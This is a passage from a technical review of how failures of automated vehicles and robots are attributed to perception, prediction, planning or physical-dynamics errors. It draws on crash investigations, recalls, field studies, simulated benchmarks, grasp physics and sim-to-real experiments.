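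Damage location is also a poor guide to whether perception or dynamics failed. In *AVOID*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) merged federal, Californian and news reports into one dataset, mostly of vehicles with only Level 2 systems, and found that the front was damaged most often. They describe this as a common problem of automated vehicles failing to recognize a hazard. That may be true of many cases, but late planning or weak braking would also lead to front damage, and the dataset can't distinguish these causes.

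The 2025 order makes it harder to compare old and new figures. Suppose another vehicle ran into the automated car in 62 of 100 crashes, and half of those 62 caused less than $1,000 of damage. The old order required reports on all 100, but the new one doesn't require reports on those 31. The share of reported crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car therefore falls from 62 per cent to 45 per cent (31 of 69), with no change in anyone's driving.

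### Two crashes with full logs

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, had the car's data and published its report in 2019.

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, it no longer used her earlier movement to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car was still travelling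 at 39 mph when it hit her.

Under the codebook, the wrong and unstable object type is a perception error, the wrong path is a prediction error, and the pause is a decision error. Correcting the pause alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because the car was about 22 metres away when the pause began, and immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would only have slowed it to roughly 16 mph. The lower speed might well have saved her life, though. A steady forecast of her path several seconds earlier would have given the car time to stop.

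The car's physical response does not appear to have contributed. At 44 mph, the car needed about 28 metres to stop at that rate of braking, and it had about 110 metres from the first detection.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Its finding doesn't use any of these categories. Official causes and failure paths through the software should be counted in separate tables, because this crash would defensibly fall under human error in the first and mostly under perception and prediction in the second.

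The Cruise case in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved two failures in quick succession. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the case and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical side. According to their report, published in January 2024, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of where the pedestrian was. Moving out of traffic would have been a reasonable response to a minor side impact. The vehicle's plan was therefore consistent with what it had perceived, and the perception error led to the pedestrian being dragged. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change what they do after a crash.

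A record with one line per crash would probably list this as a collision started by another driver, which describes the first impact but omits the part Cruise could most easily have prevented.

### Recalls and federal investigations

Recall reports cover more kinds of failure but explain them in less detail. Manufacturers write them on an NHTSA form that has a field for the cause. Waymo left that field blank in its report on the flooded road in San Antonio, described earlier, and in its report on freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

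NHTSA adds a component code, which identifies the affected system but doesn't show why it failed. In NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the code lists the electrical system, then driver assistance within it, then self-driving software. The same code would apply whether the software missed a sign, made a bad forecast or chose a reckless plan.

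The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor measure of how common each cause is. A robotaxi company runs much the same software on every car, so each recall tends to cover the whole fleet. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), then 3,871 over construction zones. In November 2026 it issued two more recalls, each for all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). These figures track the growth of the fleet, so adding them up by cause would not give a meaningful share for each cause.

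The recalls do provide examples to classify. The table's columns follow the modules that *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists for a typical driving system, except that sensing and perception share a column and prediction has its own. "No sign" means that nothing published points to an error at that stage, whether or not anyone checked for one.

| Case | Sensed | Predicted | Planned | Executed |
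|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Object type wrong and unstable | Wrong path | Braking delayed by a second | No sign of error |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Pedestrian lost, impact misread | No sign | Pulled over on bad information | No sign |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | No sign | Wrong path | No sign | No sign |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Pole judged harmless, map incomplete | No sign | Drove into it | No sign |
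| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–24 | Unknown | No sign | Unknown | No sign |
| Waymo, school bus, 2025 | Bus detected, stop arm unknown | No sign | Moved off too early | No sign |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Water detected, depth unknown | Unknown | Slowed but drove on | Flood carried the car away |
| Waymo, freeway closures, 2026 | Unknown | No sign | Entered closed section | No sign |
| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Did not stay stopped | No sign |
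| Zoox, hard braking, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Braked too hard | No sign |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | No sign | Wrong path | No sign | No sign |
| Tesla, poor visibility, 2024 | Probably degraded | Unknown | Unknown | No sign |

Two of the prediction cases are unusually clear because the software detected the other vehicle but mispredicted its movement. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. According to Waymo's recall report, the software misjudged where the pickup would go because the pickup's orientation didn't match its direction of travel. In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas predicted that a car approaching from the side would keep moving into the robotaxi's path. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi could not avoid it.

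The pole crash is harder to classify. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The car had detected the pole, but its software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. Under the codebook the low score is a perception error, though it might sound like part of the decision, because it is a false report about an object and the planner acted on it. The missing edge is an error in the map, which also counts as a perception error.

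Waymo also recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Perception errors may have caused these collisions, since a thin chain is hard for a sensor to pick up, but the type of obstacle isn't enough to establish the cause. The pole collision shows that a vehicle can hit an object that is in plain view of its sensors and in its software's list of objects.

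NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes one event in some detail. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The slowing suggests that the car had recognized the bus. It could have stopped detecting the arm, or it could have detected the arm and applied the wrong rule. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until just before a release on 5 November, so an update may have introduced the fault or made it worse. Knowing this is useful for a repair but does little to show which of the two explanations is right.

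Two accounts of the construction-zone recall would lead to different codings. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) states that the software reportedly could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures, which would be a perception error. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* states only that the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. A car could do that because it failed to detect the sign, misread it, or planned a route that ignored it. Without the logs, the sensing column has to stay "unknown".

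The Tesla row comes from an investigation, not a recall. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras. This is the clearest perception question in the table, but it also involves a decision, because a system that detects poor visibility should slow down or hand control to the driver.

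Percentages from this table would be misleading, because seven of the 12 rows contain at least one "unknown" and the cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled. Still, sensing or prediction definitely went wrong in five cases, and the available evidence shows no case in which the failure began with the car's physical response.

### Looking for tyres, brakes and steering

Of the robotaxi recalls, the one involving a flooded road is the closest to a dynamics case. Its recall report lists the safety risk as loss of vehicle control, which describes the car's physical response. Whichever error sent the car into the water, the flood did the damage by carrying it where the controller hadn't sent it. Under the codebook, the origin is an environment change and dynamics is the last step in the route.

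None of the other robotaxi cases above involves low friction, worn tyres, weak brakes or faulty steering. The Zoox braking recall is not an exception, because the brakes apparently did what the software commanded.

This is partly because of where such faults get filed. If the steering fails on a robotaxi built from an ordinary production car, the recall may come from the carmaker and cover every car of that model. In February 2025, for example, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars because their power steering assistance could fail. Such a failure is a dynamics problem for any software driving the car, but someone who searches only for self-driving recalls won't find it.

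The best evidence on friction comes from an investigation of Level 2 cars. When NHTSA closed its long inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Share of 467 |
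|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 | 45% |
| Left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet roads | 145 | 31% |
| Left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 | 24% |

Almost a third of the classified crashes happened where the tyres had less grip than usual. This is very different from the pattern in the robotaxi recalls, and it is evidence against the claim that dynamics crashes hardly ever happen.

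The 31 per cent is only a rough estimate of the share of dynamics errors. "Low traction" describes the road, and NHTSA's summary doesn't compare each car's commands with its response. Some cars may have left the road because rain hid the lane markings. In others, the driver may have set a speed too high for any controller to manage in the wet, which is closer to a human decision error. Some of the 211 frontal crashes may also have involved poor braking that nobody looked for. The low-traction share would be 15 per cent if all 956 crashes were counted.

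### Why the robotaxi record has so few

The two records probably differ more because of where the cars drive than because of how well they handle. Tesla owners use Autopilot in whatever weather they encounter. A robotaxi company decides each day which roads its cars may use, and for most of their history American robotaxis have operated in places like Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where ice is rare.

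Waymo used this control after the San Antonio flood. It limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur and changed its operations during intense rain, according to TTNews (2026). It also temporarily suspended service in the city. These sensible precautions would reduce the number of cars lost to floods even if the software were no better at assessing water.

Exposure to ice can greatly change a fleet's mix of perception and dynamics crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has one perception crash per million miles on any surface. It has 0.01 dynamics crashes per million miles on good roads and 50 per million on ice.

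| Miles driven on ice | Perception crashes | Dynamics crashes | Dynamics share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 5 million | 100 | 251 | 72% |

The cars and their software are identical in both rows. The invented rates are extreme, but milder ones would support the same conclusion. A share of crashes describes a fleet in its operating conditions and can't be applied to a fleet that drives elsewhere.

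Ordinary driving also hides errors in the transition model. The fraction of the available grip that a car uses when it brakes is roughly

u = a / (μg)

where a is the braking rate, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared uses about 32 per cent of the grip when μ is 0.8. If the real value is only 0.5, it uses 51 per cent, and the car still slows exactly as the planner expected. The planner can be badly wrong about the road for thousands of miles without any consequence.

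The mistake appears when the car needs to brake at 7 m/s². It can do so if the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, but if μ is 0.5, it can brake at no more than 4.9 m/s².

Emergency braking usually follows another error, such as a late detection or a wrong forecast. Dynamics errors therefore tend to come second in the sequence, where the earliest-error rule misses them. If the Tempe crash had happened on ice, with μ at 0.1, the car would have needed almost 200 metres to stop from 44 mph. It had only 110 metres from the first radar detection, so it could not have stopped in time even with perfect perception from that point.

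However, the absence of loss-of-control cases from federal robotaxi investigations is evidence that dynamics errors seldom start serious crashes in the places and weather where robotaxis have operated so far. Investigators concentrate on severe crashes, and a car that loses control at speed is likely to crash severely. If robotaxis regularly lost control at speed, at least one such case should have appeared in the investigations by now.

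Evidence from NHTSA investigations is weaker than it looks, because the agency's order exists to find defects in driving systems. A car that fails to stop for a school bus on a dry road plainly has such a defect, but a slide on a wet bend can be blamed on the weather and may never be investigated.

### Share of crashes and share of harm

A cause can be rare and still account for much of the injury and damage. If cause c produces n_c crashes with average harm h_c, its share of the harm is

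n_c h_c / Σ n h

with the sum taken over all causes. Suppose 95 crashes begin with perception errors and cause one unit of harm each, and five begin with dynamics errors and cause ten units each. Dynamics then has 5 per cent of the crashes and 34 per cent of the harm.

It is unclear whether real dynamics crashes are worse than average. Song and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of California crashes that linked poor road surfaces to more serious damage to the automated vehicle. This fits the idea that poor grip makes crashes worse, but rain also shortens a camera's view, and in a rear-end collision the other car may have been the one that slipped.

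The Autopilot figures don't show the same pattern. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 of the 29 people who died in all 956 crashes, which leaves 15 deaths among the other 745. If those 15 were spread evenly, about three would be in the low-traction group, and low traction would account for a much smaller share of the deaths than of the classified crashes. But the even spread is an assumption, and the true number could be anywhere from none to 15.

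Severity figures also depend heavily on who collected the cases. In Song and colleagues' California reports, 12 per cent of crashes involved any injury. Among the 52 news reports in the AVOID dataset, 43.8 per cent involved a death or an incapacitating injury, because journalists tend to report serious crashes. A share of harm calculated from news reports would therefore mostly reflect which crashes editors chose to cover. In the official records, many entries don't list severity.

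How well a car brakes affects the harm done in a crash, even when poor braking didn't cause the crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and the child had minor injuries. The brakes evidently worked as expected, so there is no sign of a dynamics error. But if the road had had half the grip, and the car had detected the child at the same moment and made the same decision, it would have hit the child at about 13 mph, with more than four times the energy.

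## Counting causes in field and laboratory robot failures

Robot failures off the road often have no public report, so most counts of their causes come from test teams, competitions and research laboratories. In the older counts, the main causes were broken hardware, software bugs and human operators, while in the newer ones they were bad grasps and poorly controlled movement. This change is weak evidence that robots have stopped breaking, because most of the newer counts come from simulators, where parts don't wear out and nobody is at the controls.

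### Field robots and their operators

Carlson and Murphy drew on ten studies of ground robots, mostly from military tests and search-and-rescue work. The robots averaged between 6 and 20 hours between failures. In one study, effectors such as tracks and arms caused 50 per cent of the failures. In another, the control system caused 54 per cent. A broken track is a dynamics error under the codebook, which suggests a large dynamics share in the first study. The share in the second could be almost anything, because a control-system failure may be a frozen computer or a bad command. Most of these robots were remote-controlled, so they had little perception software that could fail.

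DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in 2015. Robots had to get out of a car, open a door, use a drill, cross rubble and climb stairs, partly by themselves and partly under remote control. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compared the teams' own accounts with videos of the event. The study's nearest thing to a count is its finding that each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The teams reported voluntarily, and the researchers had competed themselves, so the accounts can't show what share of failures each cause produced.

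The accounts show a wide mix of other causes. In a perception error, the AIST-NEDO team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon, had trouble with variations in friction, which affect the physical response. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Forearm motors on Atlas, a humanoid that several teams used, overheated and shut down. Three teams found software bugs that their practice runs had missed, and one bug helped cause a fall on the stairs.

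Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. This doesn't rule out dynamics errors, since a slow robot can push against something with more force than its controller expects. They write that falls often began when a robot pushed or pulled itself over, and that researchers had paid too much attention to recovery from outside pushes.

The team's own robot nearly fell during the drill task. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings to judge whether it was about to lose its balance. When the estimate moved outside the safe region, the robot froze, and the operator steered it back. In a rehearsal, the software used the same kind of estimate to detect that the robot had caught on a door frame, and the controller delayed the robot's next step. A list of falls would omit these near-falls, though each began with an unexpected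 physical response.

A list of failed tasks can also omit hardware faults. The team's Atlas ran for hours or, at most, days between failures, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. A team that plans for one working arm can complete a task with the other arm broken, and the fault then doesn't affect the score.

Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, asked developers what usually went wrong. They received 61 complete answers to a survey sent out in January 2015, and 86 per cent of the participants were university researchers or doctoral students. On a five-point frequency scale, hardware faults scored highest, followed by configuration, coordination between components, deployment, communication between programs, and logic errors.

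The list had no category for perception. It deliberately left out the environment, because a difficult environment isn't a defect in any component, but eight of the 13 causes that participants added concerned complex or changing surroundings. The ratings also fit poorly with the participants' examples. Of the 21 bugs they described as typical, ten were basic programming errors such as memory leaks. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers fix such errors immediately and don't think of them as system failures. Because ratings from memory reflect what developers find frequent or memorable, they can't be used to work out the percentage of failures due to each cause.

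### Near misses on real arms

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) tested three of these models and ACT, a simpler model that takes no instructions, on a real two-armed ALOHA robot. The tasks were to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts.

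They report 50 trials for each combination of task, model and setting, or 2,400 trials across three settings. Success rates from 50 trials must be even percentages, but many of the reported rates are odd, such as 87 and 29 per cent, so the real number of trials is uncertain.

The researchers label each failure by its earliest causal error and describe four common patterns: the gripper misses its grasp, it lets go too early or too late, the robot carries out the wrong instruction, or its movement gradually drifts off course. When objects were in new positions, two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80 per cent of the time, but then often failed because of a small misalignment. When the gripper tried to pick up the sponge, the misalignment was less than 1 centimetre.

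Zhang and colleagues attribute the missed grasps mainly to errors in locating objects and to noisy depth readings. That is plausible, but a slack joint in the arm could cause the same misses. They also write that several symptoms can occur in one trial, which makes the cause hard to find, and they call for better instruments.

Success rates in different settings offer some indirect evidence about the causes of failure. ACT succeeded in 48.3 per cent of trials on average when objects were placed as in training, but in only 17.8 per cent when the same objects were in random positions. Moving a sponge does not change its friction or the robot's motors, so the extra failures probably came from errors in the model's perception or choice of actions. Another model, π0, fell only from 72.3 to 66.8 per cent. Both models used the same robot, so most of ACT's loss could have been avoided without changing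 the hardware.

### Failures inside simulators

The next three studies took their failure counts entirely from simulation. A dynamics error can still happen there, for example when a controller assumes an object will stay in the gripper and the simulated object slips. But a reality gap can't cause failures when the robot runs only in simulation, so these counts can't show how many real failures it causes.

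Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a simulated robot with an arm on a moving base. The robot had to do household tasks of 2 to 15 steps, such as moving objects between parts of a kitchen. They ran each of 20 tasks five times, and the robot failed in 81 of the 100 runs.

| Cause | Failures, out of 81 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% |
| Navigation and positioning of the base | 21 | 25.9% |
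| Local manipulation | 43 | 53.1% |

The researchers chose the earliest error that the robot did not recover from and that prevented it from finishing. They counted an error as recovered if the robot completed the affected step within its next three attempts to replan. Three runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed labels, and people checked them against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of every object. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 randomly sampled failures. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86. Agreement was good on the three broad categories, but "local manipulation" covers both a badly located target and a badly placed gripper.

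The same study tried repairs without retraining the network that moves the robot. The repairs gave the planner worked examples and a visual memory, and added checks that could move the base or the gripper. Success rose from 19 to 47 per cent. Cases of poor base position fell from 11 to 1, and misaligned or empty grasps fell from 10 to 3. The grasp repair re-estimated the target's position from a depth camera, while the simulated friction stayed the same, so most of those ten grasps probably failed because the gripper was in the wrong place. Changes to the base position may also have helped. On two real-robot tasks, the repairs raised success from 5 to 13 trials out of 20.

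In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*, Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026) counted 231 failures in 352 episodes with a simulated Franka arm. Manipulation and perception were the largest categories, followed by errors in understanding the task, such as using the wrong container. Typical manipulation failures included slips, drops and grasps of a neighbouring object. Grasping a neighbouring object could equally be a perception error, if the software had that object's position or identity wrong. In many of the failures they labelled as perception, the robot never located the target.

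Those 231 failures come from an earlier round of tests. The researchers later reran episodes that had suffered from rendering faults and timeouts, and success rose from 34.4 to 36.1 per cent, so the simulator may have caused a few of the labelled failures. In 79 per cent of the failed episodes, the robot stopped before its time ran out, because it gave up, used up its planning turns or wrongly decided that it had finished. A slip may have led to the failure in such an episode, but the robot still had time to try again.

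Dey and colleagues also measured the effect of old information. Their robot reacts to current camera images, but a slower network interprets the scene and the instruction. With a fresh interpretation, the robot succeeded in 20.5 per cent of episodes. When the interpretation was about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds old, success fell to 15.6 per cent if the software took its age into account and to 11.2 per cent if the software treated it as current. Part of the harm from a delay therefore comes from treating old information as current, which a timestamp can prevent.

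### What a label can miss

The largest recent count comes from a separate team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Embodied First Exam*, they gave simulated robots to eight coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. An agent could command the robot directly, write a controller for it or train a policy. The researchers had language models label 6,779 attempts, of which 5,272 had failed. They excluded 500 failures in which a content filter had stopped the agent or the agent had never submitted an answer, leaving 4,772.

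Each failure could be assigned up to two root causes. "Control" appears in 68 per cent of failures and "cognition", which includes perception as well as planning and misread instructions, in 12 per cent. Another 21 per cent were assigned no root cause. As in the disengagement studies, the "control" figure does not measure dynamics errors alone, because it includes unsuitable grasps, poor trajectories and badly tuned settings, all of which the agent chose. In 47 per cent of failures, the cause is labelled "control" with nothing more specific.

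Perception appears as a cause in only 4 per cent of failures in the exam's standard setting, where the agent depends on the robot's sensors. This figure is probably too low, because the labelling models were given videos and logs but not the simulator's exact state, and they listed a cause only if the evidence supported it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate and a wrong movement often look the same.

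A further experiment avoided relying on the labels by letting the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, request the exact state of every object. On 391 tasks, this raised its success rate from 28 to 45 per cent. With unlimited simulator resets instead, the rate rose to 53 per cent, and with both it reached 68 per cent.

Giving the agent the exact state removes errors about where objects are, but it can also make planning easier. Some of the failed tasks would have succeeded on a second try without it, and the researchers estimated how many from a run with no extra help. In that run, the interface also stopped telling the agent when it had succeeded. The table covers 256 GPT-6 Astra failures whose stage the researchers could identify. A precise stage needs a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object, while a coarse stage may only need an object in a container.

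| Stage where the task failed | Failures | Solved on a second try | Solved with exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 91 | 19% | 21% |
| Coarse | 97 | 14% | 34% |
| Changing a material, such as pouring or drawing | 36 | 28% | 42% |
| Other | 32 | 16% | 28% |

Giving the agent the exact state solved about 76 of the 256 failures, and a second try solved about 46. The difference of 30 failures, or 12 per cent, is three times the share labelled as perception errors across all eight agents. Almost none of this gain came at precise stages, such as tight fits and catches. Exact state hardly helped there unless the agent could also practise, while resets alone solved 36 per cent of the failures. This suggests that the agent's main difficulty at these stages was finding a movement that worked.

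One task, in which a robot hand had to fit the front guard onto a fan, produced both perception and dynamics errors. Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, when the fit allowed only 5, and the failure was labeled as a wrong estimate of how the guard sat in the hand. GPT-6 Astra fitted the guard twice, but each time it came off as the fingers withdrew. A results table would count both as failures to assemble the fan. A better camera might have helped with the first, but it would not obviously have kept the guard on in the second.

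### Why shares change when the robot improves

A cause's share of failures can rise even if the cause becomes no more likely. Suppose a robot attempts 100 jobs. Bad plans ruin 40, and the robot fails to grasp the object in half of the remaining 60. Grasping accounts for 30 of the 70 failures, or 43 per cent. If engineers fix the planner completely, the robot attempts a grasp in all 100 jobs and fails in 50. Grasping now accounts for every failure, though the robot still fails half its grasps, as before.

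Similarly, as the researchers in the mobile manipulation study repaired planning and base positioning, more episodes reached the later steps, and manipulation became the dominant remaining problem.

One remedy is to divide the number of failures at a step by the number of times the robot reached it. In the *Embodied First Exam*, lost holds make up 17.4 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the settings without full simulator access, a larger share than for any other agent. But GPT-6 Astra also got further than the others, and it lost its hold in 5.6 per cent of the steps it reached that required a grasp, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other seven agents together. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-6 Astra has the weakest grip.

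### Comparing the machines

The counts use different categories and different kinds of evidence, so the percentages below don't form a ranking.

| Study | Robots | Basis | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy | Ground robots | Ten field studies | Effectors in one study (50%), control system in another (54%) |
| Atkeson and colleagues | Humanoids and other disaster robots | Teams' accounts of a competition | Operator errors in all of the top six teams |
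| Wienke and Wrede | Mostly research robots | 61 developers' ratings | Hardware |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-armed robot | Laboratory trials | Missed grasps, mistimed releases, wrong instructions, drift |
| Wang and colleagues, *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* | Arm on a moving base | 81 simulated failures | Local manipulation (53%) |
| Dey and colleagues | Single arm | 231 simulated failures | Manipulation and perception |
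| Wang and colleagues, *Embodied First Exam* | 47 robots | 4,772 simulated failures | Control (68%) |

Hardware faults are the most common cause of failure, or close to it, in records of physical machines used for long periods. Simulated tests record no hardware faults because they contain no worn cables or hot motors, so a company can't use their counts to estimate how many spare parts it needs. Operator error is also missing from the simulated counts because the newer robots act without a person steering them.

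The type of robot also affects what goes wrong. The table below shows only the more common visible problems in the *Embodied First Exam*. A single failure could have two of them.

| Robot | Failures | Lost balance or gait | Never made the needed contact | Inaccurate position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 972 | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Arm on a moving base | 1,185 | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| Humanoid | 1,073 | 32% | 12% | 18% |
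| Four-legged | 74 | 86% | 0% | 1% |

Dexterous hands most often failed to make contact at all. The 86 per cent figure for four-legged robots comes from a single set of tasks, all about moving the body, so it would be lower for a robot that mostly carried parcels. The labelling rule also favours falls. If a robot fumbled an object and then fell over, the failure was normally labelled a fall, because the robot couldn't undo the fall.

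Loss of balance and contact aren't causes in the codebook's sense either, because each can have different causes. A robot may fall because its foot slipped, because it chose a bad step, or because it misjudged the ground, as the AIST-NEDO robot did. Perception errors are easiest to identify when the robot never finds its target, as in many of the failures that Dey and colleagues labelled.

Few comparable public counts exist for working legged robots, drones and warehouse robots. The *Embodied First Exam* includes three failures by a simulated flying robot with an arm, which lost its grip on the object each time. Three cases are too few to estimate the share of failures due to each cause, and the simulation provides little evidence about gusts, worn rotors or lost satellite signals.

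### What a failed grasp can hide

"Grasp failure" means that an observer saw an object stay on the table or fall from the gripper. The robot may have misplaced its fingers, the surface may have been more slippery than the controller assumed, or both.

Take a gripper with two narrow fingertips that closes on an upright can of radius R. If the fingers close at a distance x to one side of the can's centre line, they press on a slope. Leaving the can's weight aside, it stays in the grip as long as

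tan θ < μ, where sin θ = x / R

and μ is the friction between finger and can. Suppose the radius is 3 centimetres and the controller assumes that μ is 0.5.

| Distance off centre | Real friction | tan θ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.3 | 0 | Holds |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.35 | Holds |
| 1 cm | 0.3 | 0.35 | Slips out |
| 1.5 cm | 0.5 | 0.58 | Slips out |

The position error is enough to cause the failure when the fingers are 1.5 centimetres off centre, but when they are 1 centimetre off and friction is 0.3, the failure takes both the position error and the friction error. On video, the can squirts out sideways in both cases. If a wrong camera reading caused the 1-centimetre error, the coder should write "perception and dynamics", as in the case of the car in the rain.

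The position error itself can have several sources. If the robot aims for the centre of the can, the distance between the fingers and that centre divides into three parts:

x_finger − x_can = (x_finger − x_command) + (x_command − x_report) + (x_report − x_can)

The first bracket is how far the arm ended up from the position it was sent to, which is a dynamics error. The second is how far the planner chose to send it from the reported centre. The third is the perception error. If the brackets are 2, 0 and 8 millimetres, the fingers end up 10 millimetres off, and 8 of those come from perception.

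To fill in the brackets, investigators need the robot's log for the reported and commanded positions, and an external tracking system for the real positions of the fingers and the can. They should measure just before contact, because a finger that touches the can early may push it. If a vision-language-action model doesn't output an object position, investigators can still isolate the arm's error, but they can't divide the remaining error between perception and decision.

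A force sensor in the fingertip can record the sideways force and the squeezing force at the moment the object starts to slide. The coefficient of friction, μ, is the sideways force divided by the squeezing force. If sliding starts at 2.4 newtons sideways under a squeeze of 8 newtons, μ is 0.3. Without such a sensor, a technician can clamp the can at a known position, centre the fingers on it by hand, close the gripper and pull on the can with a spring scale.

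Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, use repetition to answer a coarser question, which is whether a failure came from the grasp or from the movement after it. In simulation, they keep the grasp fixed and rerun the rest of the task K times with small random changes. The success rate for grasp g is

q(g) = (number of successful runs) / K

If most runs with a grasp succeed, the grasp was workable, so the researchers blame a failed run on the later movement. If few succeed and the object slips or drops, they blame an unstable grasp. They use a separate label for grasps that touch the wrong part of the object for the task, and they discard ambiguous cases or divide the blame. They then train a model on these labels to judge new failures.

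Repeating a fixed grasp K times is more informative than labeling a single video, but it can't distinguish a position error from a friction error. Either one affects all K runs and produces a low success rate with slips. A weak controller can also shake a sound grasp loose in every run, and the rule would then attribute the failures to the grasp.

Even this coarse attribution seems useful for training. Xu and colleagues tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on eight simulated tasks. When they tried to improve the grasp and the later movement together without attribution, PPO's final success rate fell by an average of 6.0 percentage points. With attribution and the training changes that depend on it, the rate rose by 31.5 points. For π0.5, a successor to π0, the rate rose by 5.6 points without attribution and by 19.5 points with attribution and those changes.

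Xu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm, with 50 trials of each of five tasks. The full method raised average success from 11.2 to 76.8 per cent, but it also chose grasps in a new way, so this result doesn't show how much the attribution contributed. The low starting figure suggests that the tasks were difficult. Xu and colleagues list camera viewpoint, hidden objects, calibration errors, uncertain contact and slipping among the things that can turn a poor early grasp into a failed task, which include both perception and dynamics problems.

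## Separating the sources by sim-to-real experiments

A video of a failed grasp is often consistent with either a sensing error or a physical one. Researchers who train a robot in simulation and then run it in reality can learn more about the cause, because they control which errors the robot encounters. They can leave one kind of variation out of training, deliberately make the real setup differ from the simulation, or connect a real machine to simulated sensors. None of these designs directly measures the share of failures that begin with perception or dynamics.

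### Leaving one kind of randomization out

Domain randomization varies physical or sensory parameters at random during training in simulation, so that the policy tolerates the real values. Researchers can find out which variations matter by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one of them and measures what changes.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, did this at OpenAI with a five-fingered robot hand that turned a block in its palm. Each time the block reached its target orientation, the hand got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets. The researchers left out three groups of variations:

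- Observation noise: random errors in the measured positions, some fixed for a whole trial and some new at every step.
- Physics randomization: changes in friction of up to 30 per cent and in masses of up to 50 per cent, along with changes in gravity, block size, joint damping and motor strength.
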